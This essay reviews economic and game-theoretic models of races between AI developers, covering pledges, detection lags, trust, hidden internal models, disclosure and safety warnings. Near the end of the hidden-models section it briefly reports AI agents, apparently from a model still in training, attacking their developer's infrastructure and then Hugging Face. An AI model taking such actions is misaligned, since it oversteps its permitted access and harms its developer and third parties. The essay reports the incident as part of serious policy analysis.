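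In the model, unsafe development is the best outcome for all the developers when the risk of disaster is below 0.33. The model leaves out harm to the public, so even a 30 per cent chance of disaster can be worth the gain in speed. For disasters that would hurt many other people, the range in which safety is better for everyone would start at a much lower risk.

The model already includes a chance that outsiders catch an unsafe developer in any round, but this has no effect on either threshold. A developer that gets caught loses only its income from that round. With the numbers that Han and colleagues use for a short race, an unsafe developer caught in every round would lose about 160 in income but win a prize of 10,000. The result is the same if the developer also loses its income in later rounds. Detection deters a developer only if it would lose something comparable to what it gains by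 cheating.

Detection is more useful in a very long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize. Without detection, starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move beats constant unsafe development once the risk of disaster is above 25 per cent. If outsiders catch unsafe developers half the time, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. The true thresholds are slightly higher, because the formula leaves out the risk of disaster that copying developers face when they become unsafe themselves.

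The results also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate developers in networks where a few have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe development becomes less common in these networks under almost all conditions, but the simulated populations have at least 100 developers and frontier AI has only a handful.

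### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this race. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

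If the thresholds above carried over to the experiment, a risk of 60 per cent would favour unsafe development and a risk of 90 per cent would favour safety. But players were about equally unsafe at both risk levels. Their choices depended more on what was happening in the race. They were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe or if they were behind. The experimenters found these patterns in an exploratory analysis after their planned tests found no effect, so the patterns need to be confirmed. They suggest that developers may respond more to what they see their rivals doing than to the level of danger.

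### Pledges with penalties

Losing some income does not deter anyone in a short race, so the same research group turned to penalties that slow a developer down. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add safe developers who slow an unsafe rival after seeing what it did, and who lose some of their own speed by doing so. In practice, this could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Such punishment reduces unsafe development where it harms all the developers, but it can also suppress risk-taking that is beneficial in the model.

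Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a system of pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if its rival also offers. The rival or an outside institution can slow down a developer that commits and then cuts corners, but developers that decline to commit can take risks without being punished.

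The simulated developers include false pledgers, who promise to be safe but never are, and punishers, who keep the promise if their rival also makes it and slow the rival down if it cheats. Punishers act unsafely against anyone who refuses to pledge, so open risk-takers cannot exploit them. When the risk is low, open risk-takers dominate. Punishers take over in the lower part of the range where safety is better for everyone but would otherwise lose. At higher risks, most developers are safe without pledging.

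Punishing false pledgers works best when it slows the punisher only a little. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, punishment reduces the false pledger's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. If punishment slows both by the same amount, the punisher stops and the false pledger wins at a speed of 0.5. False pledgers then survive in the population.

In the model, developers always notice a broken pledge and can punish it in the next round. For a rough estimate of how much this assumption matters, suppose that a punisher notices each unsafe round with probability *d*, and that every detection slows the cheat for one round. The cheat's average speed is then 1.5 − *d* and the punisher's is 1 − 0.3*d*. The punisher is faster only if *d* is above 0.71, which would be hard to achieve for a breach such as a skipped internal test.

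A much lower chance of detection is enough if being caught once slows the cheat for the rest of the race. In a race of 100 steps, the punisher then wins if it catches the cheat within the first 36 rounds. Even a 5 per cent chance of detection in each round gives it an 84 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. For hidden breaches, making the consequences last may therefore be more practical than trying to catch every one.

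The penalties are harder to reproduce. Few companies could slow a rival by two-thirds by complaining to a regulator or refusing to work with that rival. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the pledges with legal contracts, which would make them voluntary to join but binding afterwards. The White House commitments were voluntary to join and never became binding. The model also assumes that honest developers are never penalised by mistake. In a real race, an honest developer could lose the whole prize to a mistaken penalty, and it could avoid that risk by never making the pledge.

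## AI developers who learn late whether a rival has slowed down

A developer that slows down for the sake of safety is betting that its rivals will notice and slow down too. If they do, everyone is safer. If they notice too late or carry on regardless, the developer falls behind and the danger remains. Unlike a company hiding a broken promise, a developer that has slowed down therefore needs its rivals to find out soon.

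### Racing when nothing is hidden

Some of the pressure to race comes from competition itself rather than from secrecy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. The firms choose only once, so they have nothing to learn later about their rivals. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

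Firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect to lose from AGI on average. A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below that critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

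A firm in this model can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. A voluntary safety commitment could have this effect, but only if rivals believe it.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release AI systems that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a disaster, after which the firm pays damages and withdraws it. A firm that releases early and alone keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

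Suppose that tests are perfect, one period's profit and the damages both equal 1, and each system has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. Releasing an untested system then loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, so the two firms together do best by testing first. But if both systems turn out to be safe, a firm with a head start gets, say, 80 per cent of the market instead of 50. If the two systems have the same flaws, both are safe 45 per cent of the time, and the head start is worth 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. Since this is more than 0.10, each firm releases its system untested whatever the other does.

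If the flaws are independent, both systems are safe only 20 per cent of the time and the head start is worth 0.06. A firm that expects its rival to wait will now wait too. But a firm that expects its rival to release will also release, because the two would share the market and therefore the first-period loss, so each would lose only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Good evidence that the rival was waiting could prevent this race, but would make no difference in the first case.

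Firms can also delay a release longer than is good for their profits. If tests are poor and the two systems are similar, each firm learns most about the safety of its own system by seeing what happens when its rival releases. Each would therefore rather let the other take the risk, and sometimes neither releases anything, even though they would earn more in total if one did. This delay may well benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that when a disaster would do great social harm, it is best for society if both firms wait, unless later benefits count for much more than early ones.

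### Why instant observation limits a race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

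In the model, two identical firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. They can then keep earning profits from what they have already built.

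Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard rate eventually reaches that growth rate, so there is a point, called the cap, at which a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival did.

Neither firm goes past the cap. If A stops there, B sees it at once and stops too, because it has nothing to gain by continuing. A can predict this, so it knows that stopping will not leave it behind. Continuing would be worse for A, because at that point the hazard is too high to be worth bearing even if B stops, and B might continue too. The same argument applies to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and that the last one still going will want to stop.

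In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit is its share of a prize. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as the firm's own technology advances. When the firms are level, pulling ahead also raises a firm's share, at a rate of 0.5. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so the firms reach the cap when

0.2*e*^(0.4*t*) = 0.3 + 0.5,

which gives *t* = ln 4/0.4, or about 3.5 units of time.

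In every equilibrium, at least one firm also continues at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting line. A firm with no competing rival gains less from each further step because it soon has most of the market. Its profits grow at a rate of 0.3 + 1/(*e*^*t* + 1), which the hazard rate overtakes at about *t* = 1.9, when the firm has 87 per cent of the market.

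With these numbers, the chance that disaster has already happened is 44 per cent at the stopping point of 1.9 and 78 per cent at 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, where one firm has the role of stopping first, both firms race to 3.5.

Instant observation ends the race, but not at the point either firm would choose. Both would do better with a binding contract to stop together. Their market shares would then stay equal, so the only reason to carry on would be the prize's growth of 0.3, and they would stop at 1.0. At a discount rate of 0.1, this would be worth 10.5 times a firm's initial profit to each of them. Racing to the cap is worth 7.3 times initial profit, less than the 10 they would have had if they had never started. But a firm that stopped alone at 1.0 would get only 3.8, because its rival would carry on to 2.3 and take 79 per cent of the market.

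### When news of a stop arrives late

The detection lag is the time between when a company changes its behaviour and when its rivals find out. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag as random, so a company that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

In a simpler example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a* = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *b* = 0.25. The hazard rate is *h* = 1 while anyone is racing, so disaster occurs after one unit of time on average. The discount rate is *r* = 0.1. The danger is so great that both firms would stop immediately if each could see what the other was doing.

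In units of a firm's current profit, the three simplest outcomes are worth:

- 1/*r* = 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1/(*r* + *h* − *a* + *b*) = 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes, and
- 1/(*r* + *h* + *b*) = 0.74 to a firm that stops without its rival ever noticing.

Now suppose that news arrives at a rate of *ω*, which makes the average lag 1/*ω*. A firm that stops first can then expect

0.74 + 9.26 × *ω*/(*ω* + 1.35).

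The fraction is roughly the chance that the rival notices in time, reduced to account for discounting and the profit the firm loses to the rival in the meantime. The 9.26 is what the firm gains when its rival stops too.

| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of racing on |
|---|---|---|
| Rival never notices | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 1.18 |
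| None | 10 | 1.18 |

The two values are equal when *ω* = *ra*/(*h* − *a* + *b*), the threshold of transparency, which is 1/15 here. If news travels more slowly than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops will probably suffer the disaster before its rival responds. Both firms stopping is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes ruin possible but not certain. If news travels faster than the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, unless disaster strikes first.

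An average lag of 15 is very long when the race lasts only one unit of time on average. A firm is willing to stop first even if its rival has only a 6 per cent chance of noticing before a disaster, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. The limit is much stricter with less extreme numbers. For example, with a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the average lag has to be below 2.3.

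A higher hazard rate raises the limit on the lag. Extra danger reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping first, because a firm that races is exposed indefinitely, while a firm that stops first is exposed only until its rival notices. Impatience lowers the limit, because the reward for stopping first arrives later.

Fast news gives each firm a new reason to wait for the other to stop first, since the second to stop gains a little extra technology. Both firms may therefore race past the cap, but not for long. With an average lag of 0.1, outlasting the rival is worth about 0.6, while each firm loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both keep racing. Holding out for even a tenth of a unit therefore loses a firm more than it can gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot past the cap is at most roughly proportional to the lag.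 Their general proof requires an average lag below about 0.05 in this example.

### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop once stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for rivals that never stop. They call these firms "crazy", but a company whose leaders sincerely believed the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

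Let *p* be the probability that a firm gives to its rival's being rational. This is the firm's trust in its rival. Stopping first is worth the amount in the table with probability *p*, and only 0.74 otherwise. With an average lag of 2, for example, the table's formula gives 3.24, so stopping first beats racing if

3.24*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*) > 1.18,

or *p* > 17 per cent.

The firms can instead agree to stop together at a set time. Neither then has to wait for the other to respond, so they need less trust. But each firm may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has really stopped. With the same lag, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three zones of trust:

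- **Below 9 per cent.** Neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Between 9 and 17 per cent.** Rational firms may stop together immediately, or they may race until disaster strikes. Both are equilibria.
- **Above 17 per cent.** Stopping together is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever unless trust is close to the boundary. At 50 per cent trust, the probability is at most 4 per cent.

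Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Suppose trust is about 8 per cent and the firms have agreed to stop now. If the rival is crazy, a firm that secretly waits gets a payoff of 1.18 instead of 0.74, a gain of 0.44. If the rival is rational, waiting prolongs the danger until the news arrives, which lowers the firm's payoff by 5.9 if the average lag is 4, but by only 3.1 if it is 1.

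The expected gain from waiting is 0.40 with either lag. With the longer lag, the expected loss is 0.49, so the firms keep their agreement. With the shorter lag, it is only 0.26, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops.

At this level of trust, the agreement to stop together fails if the average lag is below 2.3, but a firm benefits from stopping first only if the lag is below 0.56. Between these two values, every equilibrium ends in disaster, although the firms could have stopped if the lag had been longer.

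Early stopping becomes possible again when the lag falls below 0.56, but the improvement is small at first. Fudenberg and Koh express trust as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and find the lowest odds at which a firm benefits from stopping first. The probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of those minimum odds divided by the actual odds. This limit is 90 per cent with a lag of 0.5 and would be 30 per cent with instant news.

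How much this matters depends on the hazard rate and the discount rate. In the example, faster news can do harm only if trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent, and few companies would sign an agreement with a rival they trusted so little. But with a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the range is from 57 to 70 per cent, which is more plausible between real competitors. The trust that firms need even when news is instant also rises, from 5 to 27 per cent.

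Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark draws on the model in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, to argue that slowing AI development will require shared information about companies' progress and tools to verify it, as nuclear arms control did. This is sound advice if the monitoring ends up fast and reliable. A partial improvement is riskier, because it might encourage companies to wait for proof that rivals have slowed down without yet making any company willing to slow down first.

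### Slowing down without stopping for good

AI companies can pause and then resume, and safety research may progress in the meantime. The same two economists include both possibilities in a new model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 as AI leaders were calling for slower development.

Each company can change its speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk as long as neither company's technology is more advanced than safety research can handle. If the leader goes beyond that level, both companies face a risk of disaster until safety research catches up, even during a pause. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

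In one of their examples, *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 0.40 to each company, in units of its initial profit. Racing is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − *a* + *b*), where *h* is now a single figure for the hazard over the whole race. The table shows how the outcome depends on *h* if the companies start level and respond only to their current positions.

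| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| *h* < (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| *h* > (1 − *g*)*a* | above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.345, so both companies would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In the example, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that always races gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced throughout. The pause is safe while it lasts, but the leader loses its lead. Above a hazard of 1, even a short break from danger is worth losing the lead.

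Companies that can resume after stopping can threaten each other with a permanent race, as in the earlier repeated game. If racing is a credible response and both companies prefer pacing to racing, this threat sustains pacing. The companies in *Racing to Ruin* could not make this threat because a company that had stopped could not start again. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could also keep a race going beyond the cap.

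Faster safety research makes pacing more productive, and also easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth by matching its speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the two limits fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. But if safety research starts too far behind, waiting for it takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

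### Hidden internal models

The threat of a race works only if companies can see when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore includes a version in which each company keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, *L*, and rivals learn about the model only when it is released.

A company that secretly switches from pacing to full speed gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, where *L* is the lag and *g* is the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. The rival then starts racing too, but it never catches up because both are now at full speed. A longer lag makes this permanent lead larger and the threat of retaliation weaker.

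In the example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time. A company that cheated for that long would build a lead of 0.30, which would make its profits 36 per cent higher than in a race between equals. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum lag falls to 0.09, because the threat of a less dangerous race is a weaker deterrent. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is. At 1 or above, it works however long the lag is, because racing is no longer worthwhile.

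Companies could therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They could let an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow their research from the inside. The evaluator would have to tell rivals how capable the hidden models were, preferably without revealing anything that would help them catch up.

The model assumes that a hidden system endangers nobody until its release, but real systems can do harm earlier. Clark describes how AI agents at OpenAI, apparently based on a model still in training, attacked the company's own infrastructure and then Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If hidden systems are dangerous from the start, secret racing is somewhat less tempting, because the company bears the risk before it earns anything. But rivals may learn of the race only when a disaster happens.

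### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models have only two firms. The argument for a cap extends to more firms, but it assumes that every firm is certain to be rational. Because the danger depends on the most advanced technology, it can persist if even one developer refuses to stop. If a company is 90 per cent sure that each of its four rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure that all four will.

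The firms also have the same costs and earn the same profits from the same technology. In the second model one firm can be ahead, but pacing may then require it to wait while its rival catches up. A real leader might refuse, particularly if it thought its lead was good for safety. The models also leave out investors, who might withdraw their money from a company that paused.

Firms in both models know how dangerous the technology is. If both firms in the contest example believed the hazard started at 0.1 when it actually started at 0.2, they would stop at 5.2 instead of 3.5. The chance of disaster by then would be 97 per cent. They could make this mistake even if they observed each other perfectly. Choi and colleagues allow for uncertainty about whether a system is safe, but their firms agree on the odds at the start, whereas AI developers disagree about them.

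*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that news of a stop is always true. A rational firm that hears such news past the cap stops immediately, so if the news could be false, a company could gain by announcing a halt and continuing in secret, an especially dangerous form of symbolic compliance. Verifying a halt would require showing that no large training run was under way anywhere in the company, which is harder than showing that a particular test took place.

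The cap depends on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that remains for as long as the technology exists. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in risk, so the firm compares the growth rate of its profits with *h*′/(*r* + *h*), where *h*′ is the speed at which the hazard rate is rising. In the contest example, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, while profits grow at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, so the condition for a cap is never met. A uniformly higher hazard rate can therefore prolong the race, because a firm that already faces a high risk of ruin has little left to protect.

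Finally, the firms count only their own lost profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* acknowledges that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about losses to society. If each firm in the contest example gave the harm to the public the same weight as its own loss, the cap would fall from 3.5 to about 1.7, and the chance of disaster before the firms stopped from 78 to 39 per cent.

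Liability law is one way to make companies care about that harm. Choi and colleagues calculate the damages that would lead a firm without competitors to release its system at the best time for society. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, those damages equal half of the total harm. With two firms, the advantage of being first can cause a premature release even when damages are set at the level that would be right for one. Damages also do little to deter a company if the disaster would put it out of business anyway.

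## When seeing more of a rival makes the race worse

In the models so far, more information mostly helps, except in a narrow range of trust where faster news of a rival's slowdown does harm. But the effect depends on what the information is about. To tell whether a rival is keeping its promises, a developer needs to know about the rival's safety effort, such as how long it tests its AI models. Learning about the rival's capability, meaning how good its AI models are and how close it is to the next advance, shows the developer how the race is going, which can give it a reason to cut safety even if nobody has broken a promise.

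### Teams that know nothing, their own capability or everyone's

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

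A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − *e* if the winner's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has no reason to think it is ahead or behind. Every team therefore chooses the same safety level, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

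A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, *s* is half the team's capability. Weak teams take more risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance.

When teams know everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the top two teams, and the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*. Suppose *e* = 1 and the gap is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and an almost 20 per cent chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its level to 0.3, where the runner-up could not win even by giving up safety altogether, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

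The table shows the average risk of disaster that these formulas give.

| | Teams know nothing | Own capability | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but today's developers can hardly remain ignorant because they can measure their own models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this kind of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

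The more useful comparison is between the last two columns. When capability matters much more than cutting corners (*μ* = 10), teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and weak teams rarely win, whereas teams that know everyone's capability take risks whenever the best two are close, even if both are strong. When cutting corners matters more (*μ* = 0.5), knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see a large gap has less need to take risks.

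None of these cases involves evidence of safety effort, and the same model suggests that such evidence could help. Suppose *e* = 0.5 and both teams know the gap is 0.25. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.5, while the runner-up expects 0.25. If both promised full safety, these payoffs would double. But the runner-up could then break its promise, win with a safety level just under 0.75, and expect almost 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the leader could see this in time to respond, the payoffs would fall back to 0.5 and 0.25, so the runner-up would do better to keep its promise. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this possibility because their teams choose only once.

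### When a small lead decides the race

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, whereas real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

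where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. The difference disappears again in a completely decisive race, where the risk is about 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

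Decisiveness matters so much because it determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. Two states that know they are equally capable will cut safety drastically if a tiny lead wins the race, but have little reason to if the result is mostly luck. States that know only their own capability respond less to a change in decisiveness. A weak state in that position keeps taking safety risks because it expects to be behind.

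A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. Information about capability that is harmless early in a race may therefore be dangerous near the end. It is hard to say how decisive the frontier AI race is. Unexpected discoveries make a race less decisive, while steady improvement of a known kind of system makes it more decisive.

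Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, when the United States was not far behind. The Americans then prioritised their delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far it had got.

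Secrecy made the race worse when one side wrongly believed it was far behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was well ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race.

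These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations and each has other possible explanations. The missile race is still a useful warning for AI, since companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress. An unverified boast can make rivals fear falling behind when they are actually ahead.

### When a safety warning reveals a lead

A company can also reveal its capability by warning people about a danger. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and said it was helping defenders fix them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing." *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of warnings that reach both defenders and competitors.

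In the model, a developer finds evidence that its system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. The evidence is verifiable, so nobody doubts the danger. But evidence of danger is more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees a warning may conclude that the sender is ahead and speed up its own research. The rival's acceleration harms an advanced sender more because its lead is more valuable.

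Suppose an advanced sender loses 4 if a rival speeds up, and any other sender loses 2. A sender gains *b* = 4 from giving a warning but loses a random amount between 0 and 10 in preparing it. A share *q* = 0.6 of the developers with a dangerous finding are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if the chance that the sender is advanced is above *u* = 0.5.

If the rival never responded to warnings, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. The chance that a sender was advanced would then be 60 per cent, so the rival would want to speed up. If it always responded, advanced developers would gain nothing from warning and would stay silent. Warnings would then come only from the others, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival therefore responds only some of the time. Ding shows that it speeds up with probability *b*/*b*†, where

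*b*† = 4 + (1 − *q*)*u*(4 − 2)/(*q* − *u*) = 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2/0.1 = 8.

The rival therefore speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced developer expects to lose 4 × 0.5 = 2 from this, which leaves it a benefit of 2, so it warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 2, which happens 20 per cent of the time. Other developers expect to lose only 1, so they warn 30 per cent of the time. Of 100 developers with a dangerous finding, 12 of the 60 advanced ones warn, as do 12 of the 40 others. Half of the warnings therefore come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

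The table compares this outcome with two policies. One is a subsidy that raises the benefit of a warning from 4 to 5. The other adds a confidential channel to defenders, which rivals cannot see and is worth 3.5 to the sender. The last row uses Ding's numerical example, in which a public warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, a confidential one lowers it by 2, and a rival speeding up raises it by 4.

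| | Public warnings only | With a subsidy | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn | 20% | 25% | 35% (25% publicly) |
| Other developers that warn | 30% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Average fall in accident risk per dangerous finding, in points | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

The subsidy produces more warnings, but the rival speeds up after more of them, and the public ends up less safe than without the increase. An official who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because there would be more of them, all true, and half would still come from advanced developers.

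A subsidy can be worthwhile if senders would otherwise gain less from a warning. With these figures, the accident risk falls most, by an average of 0.27 points, when the benefit of a warning is 3. A subsidy that raised a smaller benefit to 3 would make the public safer, but here the benefit is already 4, so any subsidy does harm.

Ding also proves that unsubsidised warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the sender's only reward is a lower risk to itself. A developer in that position would pay to send a warning only if the warning lowered its risk by more than the rival's response raised it. The guarantee fails if the developer gains from the publicity, or if the rival's haste mainly endangers other people.

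The confidential channel works by giving advanced developers another way to warn. If the rival responded to public warnings as often as before, advanced developers would all use the channel instead, and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. The rival therefore responds to them much less often, which makes both kinds of developer more willing to warn.

Compulsory public warnings would be the worst option in this example. The rival would know that 60 per cent of them came from advanced developers and would speed up after each one. Each dangerous finding would raise the accident risk by 1 point, because the rival's response adds 4 points and the warning removes 3. Compulsory confidential reports would lower the risk by 2 points, provided they did not leak.

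The model assumes that rivals could catch up. If the sender had an unbeatable lead, news of its progress would discourage rivals instead. The model also assumes that a warning contains no direct evidence of progress, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its own warning.

There is little evidence of how real rivals respond to warnings. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives selected users access to its models for cyber defence, but public records cannot show whether the announcement affected its release schedule. Rumours of progress can change what a rival works on. OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

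### Players who could see each other's choices

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experimental race that provides some evidence about how people respond to a rival's safety effort. After each round, players saw whether their opponent had chosen safe or unsafe development, along with the opponent's progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

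The experimenters' preregistered hypotheses failed, including one that players' attitudes to risk would influence their choices. An exploratory analysis found that, among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. In the type of regression the experimenters had planned, the figure was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

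The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is even weaker, because the direction of the effect changed between versions of the analysis.

The experiment cannot show whether visibility made players less safe overall, because everyone could see everything. If people copy each other, seeing an opponent's choices makes them safer when the opponent plays safely and less safe when the opponent doesn't. A better test would hide opponents' choices in some pairs and their progress in others.

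### Which disclosures help

The case for disclosure is strongest for verified evidence that a company is keeping a specific safety promise. For example, an auditor can confirm that a developer tested a model for three months but keep the model's performance confidential. Rivals then have a reason to keep their own promises but learn little about who is ahead. But if most companies are already cutting corners, publishing that fact could lead the rest to do the same.

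Developers often find it hard to reveal their safety effort without also revealing their capability. Many safety frameworks require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, so announcing those safeguards reveals that the developer has reached that level. Audit reports that cover a company's practices as a whole and are published on a fixed timetable would reveal less about its capability.

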